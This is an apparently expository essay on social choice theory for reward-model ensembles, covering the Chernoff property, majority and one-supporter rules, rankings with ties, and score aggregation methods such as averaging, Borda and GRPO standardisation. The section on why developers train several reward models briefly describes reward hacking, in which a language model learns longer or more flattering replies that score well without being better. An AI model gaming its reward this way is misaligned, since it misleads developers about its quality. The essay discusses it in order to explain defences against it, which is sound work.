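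Five voters are enough to produce the rule by majority. For each option from 1 to 5, we take one voter that rejects option 0 only when that option is on the menu, and never rejects anything else. If m of these five options are on a menu with option 0, then 5 − m voters endorse option 0, which is a majority when m is at most two. All five voters endorse every other option on the menu. If the rule instead dropped option 0 from every menu of three or more, we could add a sixth voter that rejects everything. Option 0 would then need four of the six votes, which it would get only when m is at most one.

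The gap between the two numbers can be very large. Kopylov calculated that explaining the previous section's rule, which kept the ten highest-scoring options out of 20, takes 92,378 rankings. At share 0, allowing arbitrary voters does not reduce this number. The rule accepts the lowest-scoring option alongside any nine of the other 19, and there are 92,378 ways to pick those nine. But 19 voters are enough for a majority. Each option except the lowest-scoring one has a voter for which that option rules out everything with a lower score and no other option rules anything out. If m options on the menu score higher than x, then x has 19 − m supporters, which is a majority exactly when m is at most nine.

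Alcantud and colleagues also prove limits that link the two numbers. If k voters are enough at share 0, then 2k are enough for a majority, because we can add k neutral voters (as above, one of these is unnecessary). Conversely, if d voters are enough for a majority, then 2^(d−1) are enough at share 0. To prove this, they replace each possible majority with a committee, a single voter that endorses an option only when all the majority's members do. An option has majority support exactly when at least one committee endorses it, and 2^(d−1) committees are enough because at most half of the 2^d groups that d voters can form are majorities.

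We can tighten this second limit by using only the smallest majorities, since every larger majority contains one of them. Five voters form ten committees of three, which matches the six-option example, and 19 voters form 92,378 committees of ten, which matches the shortlist. Neither rule can have a smaller majority population, because four voters form only four committees of three and 18 voters form only 43,758 committees of ten.

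Duggan (2019), *Weak rationalizability and Arrovian impossibility theorems for responsive social choice*, contains a theorem with the same two-level structure. Choices have the Chernoff property exactly when they are a union of intersections of the sets of unbeaten options under a fixed collection of acyclic relations. Each intersection corresponds to a committee whose members must all agree, and an option is chosen if any committee endorses it. The torn voter is equivalent to such a committee with two members. For one member the referral beats full, and for the other short and full both beat the referral, so they cannot agree on any option when the menu is full and referral. Stewart reports that Duggan also gave an example showing that the intersections are necessary.

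Majority endorsement can require thousands of voters. Consider rules for 20 options that always accept 19 of them. These rules accept the remaining option, z, alongside up to eight others and reject it alongside ten or more. Alongside exactly nine others, each rule may accept or reject z. There are 92,378 menus with z and exactly nine others, so there are 2^92,378 such rules, and all of them have the Chernoff property. A voter affects whether the rule accepts z only through the set of options that rule out z for that voter, and 20 options have 2²⁰ subsets. Populations of K voters can therefore produce at most 2^(20K) different patterns of accepting z, so some of these rules need more than 4,600 voters.

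The three-reply rule needs fewer voters at share 0 than for a majority, the six-option rule needs fewer for a majority, and a four-option rule that Alcantud and colleagues gave in 2022 needs three in both cases. They did not find a general test for telling these cases apart, or a way to find the share at which a given rule needs the fewest voters. They also left open whether computing the number of voters needed, at share 0 or for a majority, is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem). An observer with a complete table of choices can find the number for share 0 by counting the largest menus for each option. This takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table doubles with every added option. The count does not give the number needed for a majority.

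### Why choices do not reveal the share

The theorem's main consequence is that the Chernoff property cannot distinguish majority support from a single supporter. If a model's choices have the property, they could come from a population in which every chosen reply has a majority, one in which a single supporter is enough for a reply to be chosen, or one in which a reply needs more than 99% of the votes. Even an observer who has seen the choice from every possible menu cannot tell which population produced the choices.

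Alcantud and colleagues consider a majority justification more solid than a liberal one because it gives a decision more robust support. But the proof shows that an option can have a majority even when most voters don't prefer it. When the model in the three-reply example chooses the full answer over the referral, the full answer has two votes out of three. One comes from the ranking, and the other comes from the neutral voter, which would endorse any reply and also votes for the referral. The torn voter endorses neither. The majority therefore depends on the neutral voter, and only one of the three voters prefers the full answer.

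The shares are interchangeable only because the voters can change along with them. For fixed voters, the share matters a great deal. If three voters each endorse a different reply on the whole menu, the rule at share 0, which requires only one supporter, accepts all three replies, and the majority rule accepts none. In *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) work out how low the share must be to guarantee that a group always chooses something when each of its members does. For large groups, if the same share applies to every menu, it can be at most about one divided by the total number of options. With ten options, a share much above 10% can leave a menu with no choice. Someone who knew the voters could therefore often tell a majority rule from a one-supporter rule, but someone who sees only the choices cannot.

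Knowing the size of the population would sometimes be enough to decide between the two explanations. Suppose a system's choices follow the six-option rule, and its developer discloses that seven voters produced them. A one-supporter rule is then impossible, because it would take at least ten voters. A majority rule is still possible, because we can add one neutral voter and one that rejects everything to the population of five without changing any choice. With ten or more voters, both explanations would be possible.

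In these calculations, the voters can be arbitrary relations. A neutral voter is also a ranking in which all the options are tied, so a reward model that gives every reply the same score could serve as one. No reward model could replace the torn voter, because a reward model always endorses its highest-scoring reply on a menu.

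## What changes when every voter must be a ranking

Three reward models can produce the choices in the three-reply example by majority, without a torn voter, as long as one of them gives two replies the same score. If reward models never gave equal scores, no number of them could produce those choices by majority. So when every voter must be a ranking, allowing ties changes which choices a majority can produce.

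A voter is guaranteed to be a ranking only if it scores each reply separately. Benavoli and Azzimonti contrast models that do this with models that predict which of two options a person prefers. A model that compares pairs need not be transitive. For example, it could favour short over full, full over referral, and referral over short. It would then endorse nothing when all three replies are available, whereas a reward model always endorses at least one.

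### Strict rankings leave no trace of the ensemble

A strict ranking endorses only the highest option on each menu. Two options cannot both come first in more than half of the rankings, so at most one option per menu has a majority, and exactly one does if the rule is decisive. Majority endorsement always has the Chernoff property, and a rule with that property that chooses exactly one option from every menu follows a single strict ranking. Any decisive rule that comes from a majority of strict rankings could therefore have come from just one.

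In the first ensemble of three reward models for the cough question, for example, the reward model that ranks short above full above referral would have made all the majority's choices by itself. An observer with a complete table of choices could not tell whether one reward model, three or three hundred produced it. Raising the required share above one half makes no difference, since two options cannot both come first in 60% or 90% of the rankings either.

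The argument needs the rule to be decisive. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) proves that choosing whatever comes first in more than half of a set of strict rankings has the Chernoff property, which it calls heredity. It also gives three rankings whose majority sometimes chooses nothing. In terms of the three replies, they are:

- short, full, referral;
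- full, short, referral;
- referral, full, short.

Each reply comes first in one ranking, so none has a majority on the whole menu, but the full reply wins a majority against either of the others alone. No single ranking could produce this pattern. If a system always replies, however, and each of its choices has majority support among strict rankings, then it chooses like one agent with one ordering, which is the oldest model in the theory.

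### One tie changes the result

Suppose we replace the torn voter and the neutral voter of the previous section with two rankings. One ranks short and full equally, both above the referral. The other ranks the referral first, full second and short last. We keep the remaining voter, which ranks short first, full second and the referral last. With three voters, two votes make a majority.

| Menu | Short and full tied, then referral | Short, full, referral | Referral, full, short | Votes out of three | Chosen |
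|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, full, referral | short, full | short | referral | short 2, full 1, referral 1 | short |
| short, full | short, full | short | full | short 2, full 2 | short, full |
| full, referral | full | full | referral | full 2, referral 1 | full |
| short, referral | short | short | referral | short 2, referral 1 | short |

Alcantud and colleagues explained these same choices with a ranking, the torn voter and a neutral voter. Three rankings can also produce them by majority. Two rankings are too few, because no two voters, whether or not they are rankings, can do so.

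The tie matters on the menu of short and full. The two strict rankings split there, one for each reply, and the third endorses both, which gives each reply a second vote. In an ensemble of 1,001 reward models, a single tie could have the same effect if the other 1,000 were evenly split.

The more options a rule accepts, the more ties the rankings must contain. If a rule chooses j options from a menu, each of them has votes from more than half of the rankings, so the rankings must on average vote for more than j/2 options on that menu. For two options, the average only has to exceed one. If a system would accept any of ten available replies, the reward models must on average tie more than five of them for first place.

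### With ties, the Chernoff property is enough

The three-reply rule is an example of a general result. A decisive rule has the Chernoff property if and only if some ensemble of rankings, with ties allowed, endorses its choices by majority. If such an ensemble exists, the rule has the property by the general argument that an option never loses supporters when other options are removed. To prove the converse, we have to build the ensemble.

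Take a decisive rule with the Chernoff property. For each option x, list the largest menus from which the rule chooses x, as in the proof for arbitrary voters. Then, for each x and each menu B on its list, construct one ranking as follows:

- all the options outside B tie for first place;
- x comes next;
- the rest of B follows one option at a time, and each next place goes to an option that the rule chooses from those still left.

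There is always an option to place next, because the rule is decisive.

If a menu A contains any options from outside B, this ranking endorses exactly those options. If A lies entirely inside B, the ranking endorses only the highest-ranked option in A. All of A was still left when we placed that option, and the rule chooses it from what was left, so by the Chernoff property the rule also chooses it from A.

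The ranking therefore endorses an option outside B on every menu that contains the option, whether or not the rule chooses it there. The ranking endorses an option inside B only on menus from which the rule chooses that option.

We can call the first kind of vote a free vote. An option z gets one free vote, on every menu, from each ranking whose menu B leaves z out. It gets additional votes on exactly the menus from which the rule chooses it, because each of these menus is contained in one of the largest menus from which the rule chooses z. The ranking for z and that largest menu puts z above everything else in the menu, so it also votes for z on the original menu.

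At this point every option has exactly its free votes on menus where the rule rejects it, and more than its free votes where the rule chooses it. But a majority requires the same number of votes for every option, and some options may have more free votes than others. To equalize them, we add rankings that put one option z last and tie all the others for first place. Each such ranking gives a free vote to every option but z. It endorses z only when z is the only option on the menu, and a decisive rule chooses z there anyway. If z has d more free votes than the option with the fewest, we add d of these rankings for z. After we do this for every option, they all have the same number of free votes. Let u be this number, and let K be the number of rankings so far.

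The last step of the proof is to make u exactly half of the total. If u is less than half of K, we add K − 2u indifferent rankings, each of which ties all the options and so gives every option one more vote. If u is more than half of K, we add 2u − K copies of a strict ranking of all the options, built by successive choice as in Alva and Doğan's proof. This ranking endorses only options that the rule chooses, so the copies add voters without giving any unchosen option a vote. In either case, every unchosen option now has exactly half of the votes, which is not a majority, and every chosen option has more than half.

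For the three-reply rule, the construction begins with four rankings. The largest menu from which the rule chooses short is the whole menu, which gives the ranking short, full, referral. There are two such largest menus for full. The menu of short and full gives referral, full, short, and the menu of full and referral gives short, full, referral again. The rule chooses referral only when it is the only reply on the menu, which gives a ranking with short and full tied above referral.

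Short has two free votes, and the other two replies have one each. Adding a ranking with full and referral tied above short gives each reply two. We don't need a sixth, indifferent ranking to bring the free votes to exactly half, because two votes out of five are already a minority and every chosen reply has at least three. The smaller ensemble in the table omits the ranking we just added and one of the two copies of the ranking short, full, referral. On each menu with at least two replies, the omitted pair gives every reply one vote, except that full gets an unneeded second vote against the referral.

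The proof requires decisiveness, and the result can fail for rules that sometimes choose nothing. The same ensemble must also apply to every menu. Alcantud and colleagues point out that if each menu may have its own ranking with ties, every decisive rule has an explanation, including those that violate the Chernoff property.

### When one supporter is enough

When voters can be arbitrary, any rule that has majority support from some population also has an explanation in which a single supporter is enough. The three-reply rule shows that this is not always true when every voter must be a ranking.

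Suppose some ensemble of rankings produced the rule at share 0, where an option is chosen if at least one ranking puts nothing on the menu above it. The rule chooses full when the only alternative is short, so at least one ranking puts full at least as high as short. That ranking must also put full strictly above the referral, because otherwise the rule would choose the referral from the menu of full and referral, and it does not. The ranking therefore puts nothing above full on the whole menu, so the rule should choose full there too. It does not, so no ensemble of rankings produces the rule at share 0.

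Allowing ties does not make more rules possible at share 0. A ranking with ties endorses exactly those options that come first under some way of breaking the ties. We can therefore replace it with all the strict rankings that result from breaking its ties, and the same options will have supporters. The possible rules are those that a fixed collection of strict rankings can explain, which Aizerman and Malishevski showed to be the decisive path-independent rules. The three-reply rule is not path independent, because removing the unchosen referral makes full acceptable. In their discussion of voting rules, Brandt and Harrenstein describe accepting every option that at least one voter ranks first as "rather unattractive". *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders* (2020) studies a more general version, in which an option must be maximal in at least one of a set of orderings that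 may leave some pairs uncompared.

*Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) describes a strict ranking as respecting a rule if the rule chooses the ranking's highest option on every menu. At share 0, every strict ranking in the ensemble must respect the rule, because the rule chooses any option that at least one ranking puts first. Every decisive rule with the Chernoff property has at least one ranking that respects it, which we can build by successive choice. If the rule is path independent, it has enough of them to account for every choice. The three-reply rule has only one, short above full above referral, so at share 0 no ranking in the ensemble can put full ahead of short.

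Under majority endorsement, by contrast, rankings can support options that the rule rejects, as long as too few of them do so at once. The third ranking in the table puts the referral first on every menu that contains it, which at share 0 would be enough to make the referral acceptable on all of those menus. Under majority rule the other two rankings outvote it, but its vote for full over short still counts.

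Share 0 is the only exception. We can adapt the last step of the proof to any share s strictly between 0 and 1. After we even out the free votes, the bar sK has to be at least u and less than u + 1.

- If the bar is below u, we add copies of the strict ranking built by successive choice. Each copy raises the bar by s, which is less than 1, so when the bar first reaches u it is still below u + 1.
- If the bar is at u + 1 or above, we add indifferent rankings. Each one reduces the difference between the bar and u by 1 − s, which is also less than 1, so the difference cannot jump from 1 or more to below 0.

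The first procedure fails when s is 0, because the threshold then stays at 0 however many voters there are. It works for any positive share. If we add ten more copies of the ranking "short, full, referral" to the three rankings in the table, every chosen reply has at least two votes out of 13 and every other reply has at most one. This ensemble produces the rule at a share of 10%, which requires more than 1.3 votes.

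The restriction to rankings therefore gives an observer some information about the share. If a decisive system's choices have the Chernoff property but are not path independent, an ensemble of rankings could have produced them by majority, but not by accepting every option that has a supporter. Either rule could have produced choices that are path independent.

For three replies, we can count how many rules each assumption allows. A decisive rule has three possible choices from each of the three pairs and seven from the whole menu, so there are 3³ × 7 = 189 decisive rules.

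| Source of the choices | Decisive rules it can produce |
|---|---|
| A majority of strict rankings | 6 |
| One ranking, ties allowed | 13 |
| At least one supporter in an ensemble of rankings | 22 |
| A majority of rankings, ties allowed | 49 |

The 49 rules are all the decisive rules with the Chernoff property. If a rule chooses one reply from the whole menu, the property allows two outcomes for each pair containing that reply and three for the remaining pair. That gives 12 rules for each of the three replies, or 36 in total. If a rule chooses two replies, there are four rules for each of the three pairs it could choose, or 12 in total. If it chooses all three, it must accept every reply in every menu, which gives one rule. At share 0, a reply that is the only choice from the whole menu must also be the only choice from both pairs containing it, which reduces the 36 rules to nine.

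So under majority endorsement, rankings can produce all 49 decisive rules that arbitrary voters can, provided ties are allowed. Without ties, they can't produce 43 of the 49.

### How many rankings it takes

It can take more rankings than arbitrary voters to produce the same rule. An example is the six-option rule, which rejects only option 0, and only on menus of four or more. Five arbitrary voters produce it by majority, each with a different option that rules out option 0, but these voters are not rankings. The first puts option 1 above option 0 but treats option 2 as equal to both, which a ranking cannot do.

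Nine rankings are enough:

- five that each put a different one of the options 1 to 5 first and tie everything else;
- two that put option 0 last and tie everything else;
- two that tie everything.

If option 0 is on a menu with m others, it gets 5 − m votes from the first group and two from the indifferent rankings. The total, 7 − m, reaches the required five only when m is at most two. Each of the other options always gets at least five votes, one from the ranking that puts it first and four from the rankings in the last two groups.

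No five rankings can produce the rule. Option 0 needs at least three votes on each of the ten menus that contain it and two other options. The same three voters cannot all vote for option 0 on two of these menus, because they would then also vote for it on the combined menu, where the rule rejects it. Each menu therefore needs a different group of three voters. Five voters form exactly ten such groups, so each menu has exactly one, and the other two voters reject option 0 there.

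This means that for any two of the options 1 to 5, exactly two rankings put at least one of them above option 0. If two rankings put option 1 above option 0, no other ranking could put any option above option 0, so option 0 would keep three votes even on the whole menu. The same holds for options 2 to 5, so each option can be above option 0 in at most one ranking. If one of the five were above option 0 in no ranking, each of the others would have to be above option 0 in two, which is impossible. So each of the five is above option 0 in exactly one ranking, and these five rankings are all different. Each ranking therefore has only one option above option 0, and ranks that option first. On the whole menu, options 1 to 5 get only one vote each, although the rule accepts all of them.

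The smallest ensemble for this rule thus has between six and nine rankings, whereas the general construction uses 60. It starts with 15 rankings, ten for option 0 and one for each of the others. Option 0 has no free votes and the others have six each, so equalizing them takes another 30 rankings. There are then 30 free votes among 45 voters, and the construction adds 15 copies of a strict ranking.

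### Scores that are close but not equal

Reward models rarely give two different replies exactly the same score, so nearly every ensemble of reward models would be in the strict case if every difference in score counted. But small differences may not mean much, and it can make sense to treat them as ties. Benavoli and Azzimonti include a model that does this among their methods for learning preferences. It is named after the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can detect, and draws on Luce's 1956 work on people who cannot tell apart options of nearly equal value.

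Suppose a reward model endorses every option whose score is within a fixed margin of the best score on the menu. This rule has the Chernoff property because removing other options cannot raise the best score, so an option that was within the margin stays within it. Equivalently, one option rules out another when its score is higher by more than the margin, so the reward model is still a voter in the sense of the general theorem. An ensemble of such models satisfies the Chernoff property under majority endorsement even if each model has its own margin.

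The margin must not depend on the menu in an arbitrary way. Suppose a reward model instead endorses every option in the upper half of the menu's score range. If the scores are 10 for short, 7 for full and 0 for the referral, it endorses short and full. Without the referral, the scores range from 7 to 10, so the upper half starts at 8.5 and the model no longer endorses full. This violates the Chernoff property.

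If score differences below a fixed margin count as ties, a reward model may no longer act as a ranking. For example, suppose a model scores short at 2.1, full at 1.4 and the referral at 0.3, and the margin is 1.2. Short and full differ by 0.7, and full and the referral differ by 1.1, so the model treats both pairs as ties. But short and the referral differ by 1.8, so the model prefers short to the referral. A ranking doesn't allow this, because if short ties with full and full ties with the referral, short must also tie with the referral.

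The relation "better by more than the margin" is still transitive. If one option beats a second by more than the margin, and the second beats a third by more than the margin, the first beats the third by more than twice the margin. But the relation fails a stronger condition called negative transitivity, which Benavoli and Azzimonti include in their definition of a strict preference. Since short beats the referral, negative transitivity requires every other reply to either lose to short or beat the referral, and full does neither. The model's choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the model endorses full but not the referral on the whole menu, yet endorses both when short is unavailable.

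With a margin of 1, the same scores do give a ranking, the one with short and full tied above the referral. We can now produce the three-reply rule without any equal scores:

| Reward model | Short | Full | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If each model endorses every reply that scores within 1 of its best, the majority accepts both short and full when only those two are available. If each model endorses only its best reply, the majority accepts only short, and the second model alone would make all the same choices. The scores are the same in both cases, so only the margin determines whether the ensemble's choices can be distinguished from a single model's.

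The same method works for any ensemble of rankings with ties. Options in the lowest tied group get slightly different scores, all less than a quarter away from 1. Those in the next group get slightly different scores within the same distance of 2, and so on. With a margin of one half, two options then count as tied exactly when they are in the same group. Reward models that never give equal scores can therefore produce every decisive rule with the Chernoff property by majority, provided that close scores count as ties.

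Margins add no decisive rules under majority endorsement, because rankings with ties already cover every rule the Chernoff property allows. They also add none at share 0. A reward model with a fixed margin always endorses its best option, so removing options it does not endorse leaves its best score and its endorsements unchanged. Its choices are path independent. *Stable and metastable contract networks* notes that combining the choices of several path-independent rules gives another path-independent rule, so margins still cannot produce the three-reply rule at share 0.

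Margins can reduce the number of voters needed. The six-option rule needs at least six rankings, but five reward models with a margin of 1 are enough. Each model gives option 0 a score of 0, a different one of the other options a score of 1.2, and the remaining four scores close to 0.6. In each model, only the gap between 1.2 and 0 exceeds the margin, so only the option scoring 1.2 can rule out option 0.

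## Ways of combining reward models, and which of them pass

Developers more often combine an ensemble of reward models by averaging the scores or taking the lowest than by requiring majority endorsement. Other methods count votes differently. Some of these rules always have the Chernoff property, even when their choices go against most of the ensemble. Others can violate it even when a majority of the reward models agrees on every menu.

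### Why developers train several reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so the language model can learn to write replies that score well without being better, such as longer or more flattering ones, which is called reward hacking. A second reward model may not make the same mistakes, so disagreement between the two is a warning sign of reward hacking.

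Ensembles are the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). In the simplest version, developers train the same kind of model several times from different random seeds, sometimes on resampled data, and use the spread of the models' scores as the measure of uncertainty.

The best-known early papers on ensembles as a defence against reward hacking appeared in 2023. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores and found that the cautious ones reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but noted that ensemble members can share failures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that some failures remain even when the members come from differently pretrained models.

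*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why shared errors matter. If the errors of n reward models cancel out on average, the loss from training on the models' mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to what the biased average rewards.

Developers may also want several reward models because people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits an ensemble whose votes match the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer the short answer to the full one, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. A single reward model has to put all the weight on one answer, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

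Halpern and colleagues add reward models to the ensemble one at a time. They train the first on the annotators' split and each later one on the remaining error, and they readjust all the weights after every addition. They trained eight models for each of four datasets, starting from versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Pairs of replies | Judgements per pair | Average share on the majority side |
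|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The judgements in PersonalLLM come from scoring models, and those in the other three datasets from people. On prompts held out from training, two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The reward models also ranked new replies differently from one another.

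This ensemble matches the annotators only when there are two replies to choose from. With three or more, majority endorsement depends on what share of people would rank a reply first, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this share cannot be determined from pairwise comparisons.

### Rules that give each reply one score

Suppose K reward models give reply x the scores r₁(x), …, r_K(x). Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

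- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which counts only the most critical reward model;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Each formula uses only the scores of x itself, so the result for x stays the same when other replies leave the menu. A system that picks the reply with the highest result therefore follows a single ranking and always has the Chernoff property. The same is true of a formula from Hahami and colleagues that links all three:

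−β log((1/K) Σ e^(−rᵢ(x)/β)).

This is close to the mean when β is large and close to the minimum when β is near zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

None of these rules has to follow the majority. In this example, two of three reward models prefer the short answer:

| | Short | Full |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 2 | 1 |
| Second reward model | 2 | 1 |
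| Third reward model | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Variance | 1.33 | 5.33 |

The mean and the minimum favour the full answer. So does the mean with a penalty for disagreement, as long as λ is below ¼. When λ is ½, the short answer wins, but the full answer's combined score is −0.33, lower than any of the three models scored it. Hahami and colleagues warn that a large penalty can have this effect.

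A system that chooses replies by their mean reward would pass any test of the Chernoff property, even if it chose a reply that two of its three reward models ranked below another reply. Its choices have majority support in some ensemble, such as three copies of the averaged model, but not in the ensemble its developers used.

### Three ways to count nine votes

Now suppose an ensemble has nine reward models:

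- four rank short above full above referral;
- three rank full above referral above short;
- two rank referral above full above short.

We can choose the reply that the most models rank first, the reply that more than half of the models rank first (majority endorsement), or the reply that no other reply on the menu beats head to head (pairwise majority).

| Menu | First places | Most first places | Majority endorsement | Pairwise majority |
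|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, full, referral | short 4, full 3, referral 2 | short | nothing | full |
| short, full | short 4, full 5 | full | full | full |
| full, referral | full 7, referral 2 | full | full | full |
| short, referral | short 4, referral 5 | referral | referral | referral |

Only the rule of most first places violates the Chernoff property. It chooses short from the whole menu but rejects it in both pairs that contain it. Without the referral, the two models that ranked it first switch to full, and full overtakes short. The book chapter *Voting Paradoxes* lists this kind of reversal among the paradoxes of elections and notes that it violates Chernoff's condition.

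The mathematician Donald Saari proved, in a series of papers beginning in 1989, that there is no limit to such reversals. We can choose any ranking for each menu of two or more options, even if the rankings are inconsistent with each other, and some population of voters, each with an ordinary ranking of the options, will produce exactly those results when each votes for a favourite on every menu. Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, sums this up as "anything can happen", and the result holds for almost all methods that give points for places in a ranking. The main exception is the Borda count, which allows some reversals but far fewer. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* reports that with six candidates, counting first places allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations of results as the Borda count does.

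We can prove the part about winners by constructing the votes. We start with many copies of every strict ranking, so all the options tie on every menu. We then settle the menus one by one, from the largest to the smallest. To move a vote from y to x on a menu B, we take a ranking that lists everything outside B first, then y, then x, then the rest, and swap x and y. Every menu we have already settled contains something from outside B, so the top option in this ranking does not change on those menus. We keep moving votes on B until exactly the options we want are tied for the most. The number of swaps does not depend on how many copies we started with, so we can start with enough copies to make every swap.

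For three replies, the rule of most first places can produce all 189 decisive rules, including the 140 that violate the Chernoff property. Someone who knows only that a system picks whatever the largest number of its reward models rank first therefore cannot rule out any pattern of choices.

Pairwise majority always has the Chernoff property, because it chooses the unbeaten options under a single relation that is the same for every menu. In the example, it chooses full whenever full is available, although only three of the nine reward models rank full first on the whole menu. It also satisfies Sen's expansion condition, which majority endorsement can violate.

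For any list of which options beat which, some set of strict rankings produces exactly those majorities, provided no two options beat each other. *Majority decisions when abstention is possible* (Larson, Matteo and Shelah, 2018) recounts this theorem by McGarvey, whose proof used n(n − 1) rankings for n options. Later proofs needed fewer. Together with Sen's theorem, this result implies that the decisive rules pairwise majority can produce are exactly those that satisfy both of Sen's conditions.

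With three replies, there are 27 possible sets of results for the three pairs. Two are cycles, in which every reply loses to another and the rule chooses nothing from the whole menu. The other 25 give decisive rules. Majority endorsement by rankings with ties can produce those 25 and 24 more, including the earlier rule that accepts either short or full when only those two are offered, but only short from the whole menu. If a decisive system's choices have the Chernoff property but violate the expansion condition, pairwise majority could not have produced them.

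The same head-to-head results can also come from an ensemble in which full does have a majority of first places. Take nine different reward models:

- two rank short above full above referral;
- three rank full above referral above short;
- two rank full above short above referral;
- two rank referral above short above full.

Full still beats short by 5 to 4 and the referral by 7 to 2, and the referral still beats short by 5 to 4. But five of these nine models rank full first on the whole menu, so majority endorsement now chooses full. An ensemble could match annotators perfectly on every pair and still be either of these two.

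### Scores that depend on the other replies

In the earlier Borda example, three reward models ranked short above full above referral, and two ranked full above referral above short. Rescoring without the referral switched the choice from full to short, which violates the Chernoff property. The ensemble still has a clear majority view, because three of the five reward models rank short first on every menu that contains it, and all five prefer full to the referral. Majority endorsement is therefore decisive here and has the Chernoff property, so the violation comes entirely from the scoring method.

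Some developers use the Borda count directly. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using it to pick a language model's final answer from several ranked lists of answers. The standard way of training a single reward model can also produce a Borda ranking. Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability that someone prefers one reply to another as a function of the difference between the two replies' scores. When annotators disagree, the scores are a compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each reply, these scores rank replies exactly as the Borda count does.

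Suppose annotators hold the five rankings above and compare all three pairs equally often. The fitted reward model scores full about 0.31 higher than short. If the training data leave out the referral, it scores short about 0.41 higher than full. But once a reward model is trained, its scores don't depend on the menu, so a system that follows it has the Chernoff property. The system would violate the property only if its developers trained a new reward model for each menu.

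The choice of training replies still matters. The same reversal would occur if the third reply were a wordier version of the full answer that every annotator ranked just below the original. Language models produce many such near-duplicates, and the survey reports a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that these can distort Bradley–Terry scores. The researchers' remedy gives less weight to replies that have many close neighbours. Developers who reduce each pair's judgements to a majority label before training get a different ranking. It follows the Copeland rule, which orders replies by how many others each one beats by majority, and it puts the short reply first in the five-ranking example.

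Standardising scores within a batch of replies is a more direct way to make them menu-dependent. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up for each reply and then standardise the totals, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps the replies in the order of their totals, whatever else is in the group.

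Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the two steps by standardising each reward within the group and then adding. They argue that adding first discards information. For example, with two pass-or-fail rewards and two replies, one of which fails both tests, the other reply gets the same training signal whether it passes one test or both. Their method distinguishes the two cases, and in their experiments it raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that one setting in the TRL training library turns the method on.

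The rewards in those experiments measured qualities such as correctness, format and length. If we set each of the five reward models' scores to its Borda points (2, 1 and 0), the same arithmetic reproduces the Borda reversal.

| | Short | Full | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Standardised among all three, then summed | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Standardised without the referral, then summed | 0.71 | −0.71 | |

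With all three replies in the group, standardising turns each model's scores into 1, 0 and −1, and full has the highest total. With only two replies, standardising turns any two unequal scores into 0.71 and −0.71, however large the gap between them. Each reward model then has one vote, and short wins by three to two. Full has the highest sum of raw scores in both groups.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which uses a variant of this method to train image-captioning models, proves that the resulting signal does not depend only on the weighted sum of a reply's rewards. It presents this as an advantage because training can then distinguish replies that reach the same total in different ways. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) raises a concern about a similar method, which divides each person's costs by their range across the available options. Changing only a third option can then break a tie between the other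 two, so someone could manipulate the result by adjusting an option that nobody would choose. Developers can avoid this dependence on other options by standardising with a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance, which again gives each reply one score.

A reversal in the training signal won't necessarily appear in the finished model's choices, because training combines signals from a huge number of groups. If a system instead used these standardised sums to pick a reply from each menu, the violation would appear directly in its choices.

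### What learned rewards do to majorities

Recent work on social choice asks whether a reward model respects the people whose judgements went into it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, set out the main requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one reply to another, it gets the higher score;
- pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences contain no cycle, the scores agree with all of them;
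- majority consistency: a reply that more than half of the annotators rank first gets the highest score.

When annotators have strict rankings and their majority preferences contain no cycle, a reward model that satisfies pairwise majority consistency also agrees with majority endorsement on every menu where that rule chooses a reply. If more than half of the annotators rank a reply first on a menu, it beats every other reply on the menu head to head, so the reward model scores it highest.

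Standard training does not guarantee even the first requirement. Ge and colleagues proved that when reward models compute a weighted sum of a reply's features, Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can produce a model that gives the lower score to a reply that every annotator prefers. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and other comparisons can influence the fit more than a unanimous one does. Hollender and Kraiczy found that replacing the weighted sums with polynomials of limited degree does not solve the problem.

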